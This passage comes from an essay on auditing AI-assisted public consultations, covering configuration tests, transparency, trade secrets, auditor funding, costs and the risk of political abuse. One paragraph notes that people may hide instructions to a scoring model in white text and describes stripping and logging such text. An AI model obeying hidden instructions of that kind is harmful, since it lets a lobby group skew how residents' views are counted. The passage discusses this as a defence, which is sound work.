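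The auditor may not say that the report has a 42% chance of being wrong. That figure is five out of twelve configurations, and it depends on which configurations somebody chose to list. Adding a third and a fourth model under overall approval alone would lower the share to five in eighteen without changing any votes. The auditor also can't conclude from the test that the buses should have won, that the contractor wanted parking to win, or that the council would have voted differently.

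The city should publish the whole table, the approval figures, the results of the repeated runs, the reason for including each configuration, and who chose the rule and when. If the city chose overall approval before the forum opened, it made an ordinary policy decision that residents can dispute, but if it chose the rule after seeing the votes, it may have been choosing the winner. A fair front-page summary for councillors would be that parking leads on overall approval, but the two ideas are nearly level under a rule that requires support in both areas.

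The auditor has to follow the same discipline. Baumann and colleagues found that selectively choosing the model and prompt could also create a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and that readers could hardly tell such an analysis from an honest one. An auditor who wanted to embarrass the city could similarly search for a configuration that changed the result, so the list has to come first.

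If parking had instead won all twelve times, that would show the result was stable under the choices the auditor varied. But every configuration would still have used the same question, the same seed statements and the comments the same moderators had let through. The two models could also share a fault. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. If both of the auditor's models overlooked the disabled drivers, the twelve results would agree despite the omission.

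### Objections to auditing

Developers object that audits expose trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for training data and model weights, but much less so for a city's question, threshold or aggregation rule. To protect sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and having different auditors examine different parts of the system. Companies already share secrets under similar conditions when they negotiate a merger. The proposals are for safety and security audits, but an auditor looking for political slant would need much of the same access.

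Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a secure system for evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small models outside live products. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. US agencies can already ask vendors for system prompts, so a city could reasonably write the same request into its contract.

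Openness can also help people cheat. Bicakci warns that applicants who know a model's scoring rules may write for the model, or hide instructions to it in white text. A lobby group could do the same in a consultation. Bicakci's system strips out hidden text and logs it. The city could also deposit a hash of its prompt before the forum opens and publish the prompt after the forum closes, which would prove that nobody had changed it in between. The aggregation rule should be public from the start, because residents are entitled to know how the city will count their votes. Publishing a rule also helps people repair it. For example, researchers found a weakness in the Community Notes formula and then added defences to its code.

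The complaint that companies pay their own auditors is harder to answer. X was able to replace a critical auditor under the Digital Services Act, and Brundage and colleagues compare the risk to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other sources of funding, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers seem poorly suited to funding audits of political slant, which rarely leads to an insurance claim. For a city consultation, a national audit office could choose the auditor and bill the council.

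The computing costs little, even for a small public body. Hourly checks for silent changes cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and a test with *API-TAIL* costs less than $0.16 in request charges and takes a few minutes of processing. Staff time costs more. A town with little of it could have people label 100 randomly chosen comments and compare their labels with the model's. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels used alone kept false positives to around 10%, against 30–40% for mixtures of human and machine labels without statistical correction. But a sample that small can easily miss rare views. If 1% of comments make a point, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is in the sample.

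No town can afford to inspect a developer's training records, and it would be wasteful for each to try. One thorough audit could serve every customer of a model, provided it lapses when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions end. Skilled auditors would still be scarce. The researchers estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

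The most serious objection is that governments could use audits to impose their own politics. The US purchasing order's examples of bias already reflect one side's complaints. A configuration test is harder to abuse than an official neutrality score because it shows which choices change a result and leaves people to argue about which choice was right. An auditor could still skew the test by selecting which configurations to include, so the auditor of the street consultation should let both campaigns nominate some before the test begins.

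It would also help if separate bodies wrote the criteria, carried out the audit and imposed penalties, and if each could be challenged in court. Bovens describes the "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation has to satisfy several forums that apply different standards. This burdens a public body, but it also makes it harder for one party to decide alone what counts as neutral. The protection is weak where the same party controls the regulator, the auditors and the courts.
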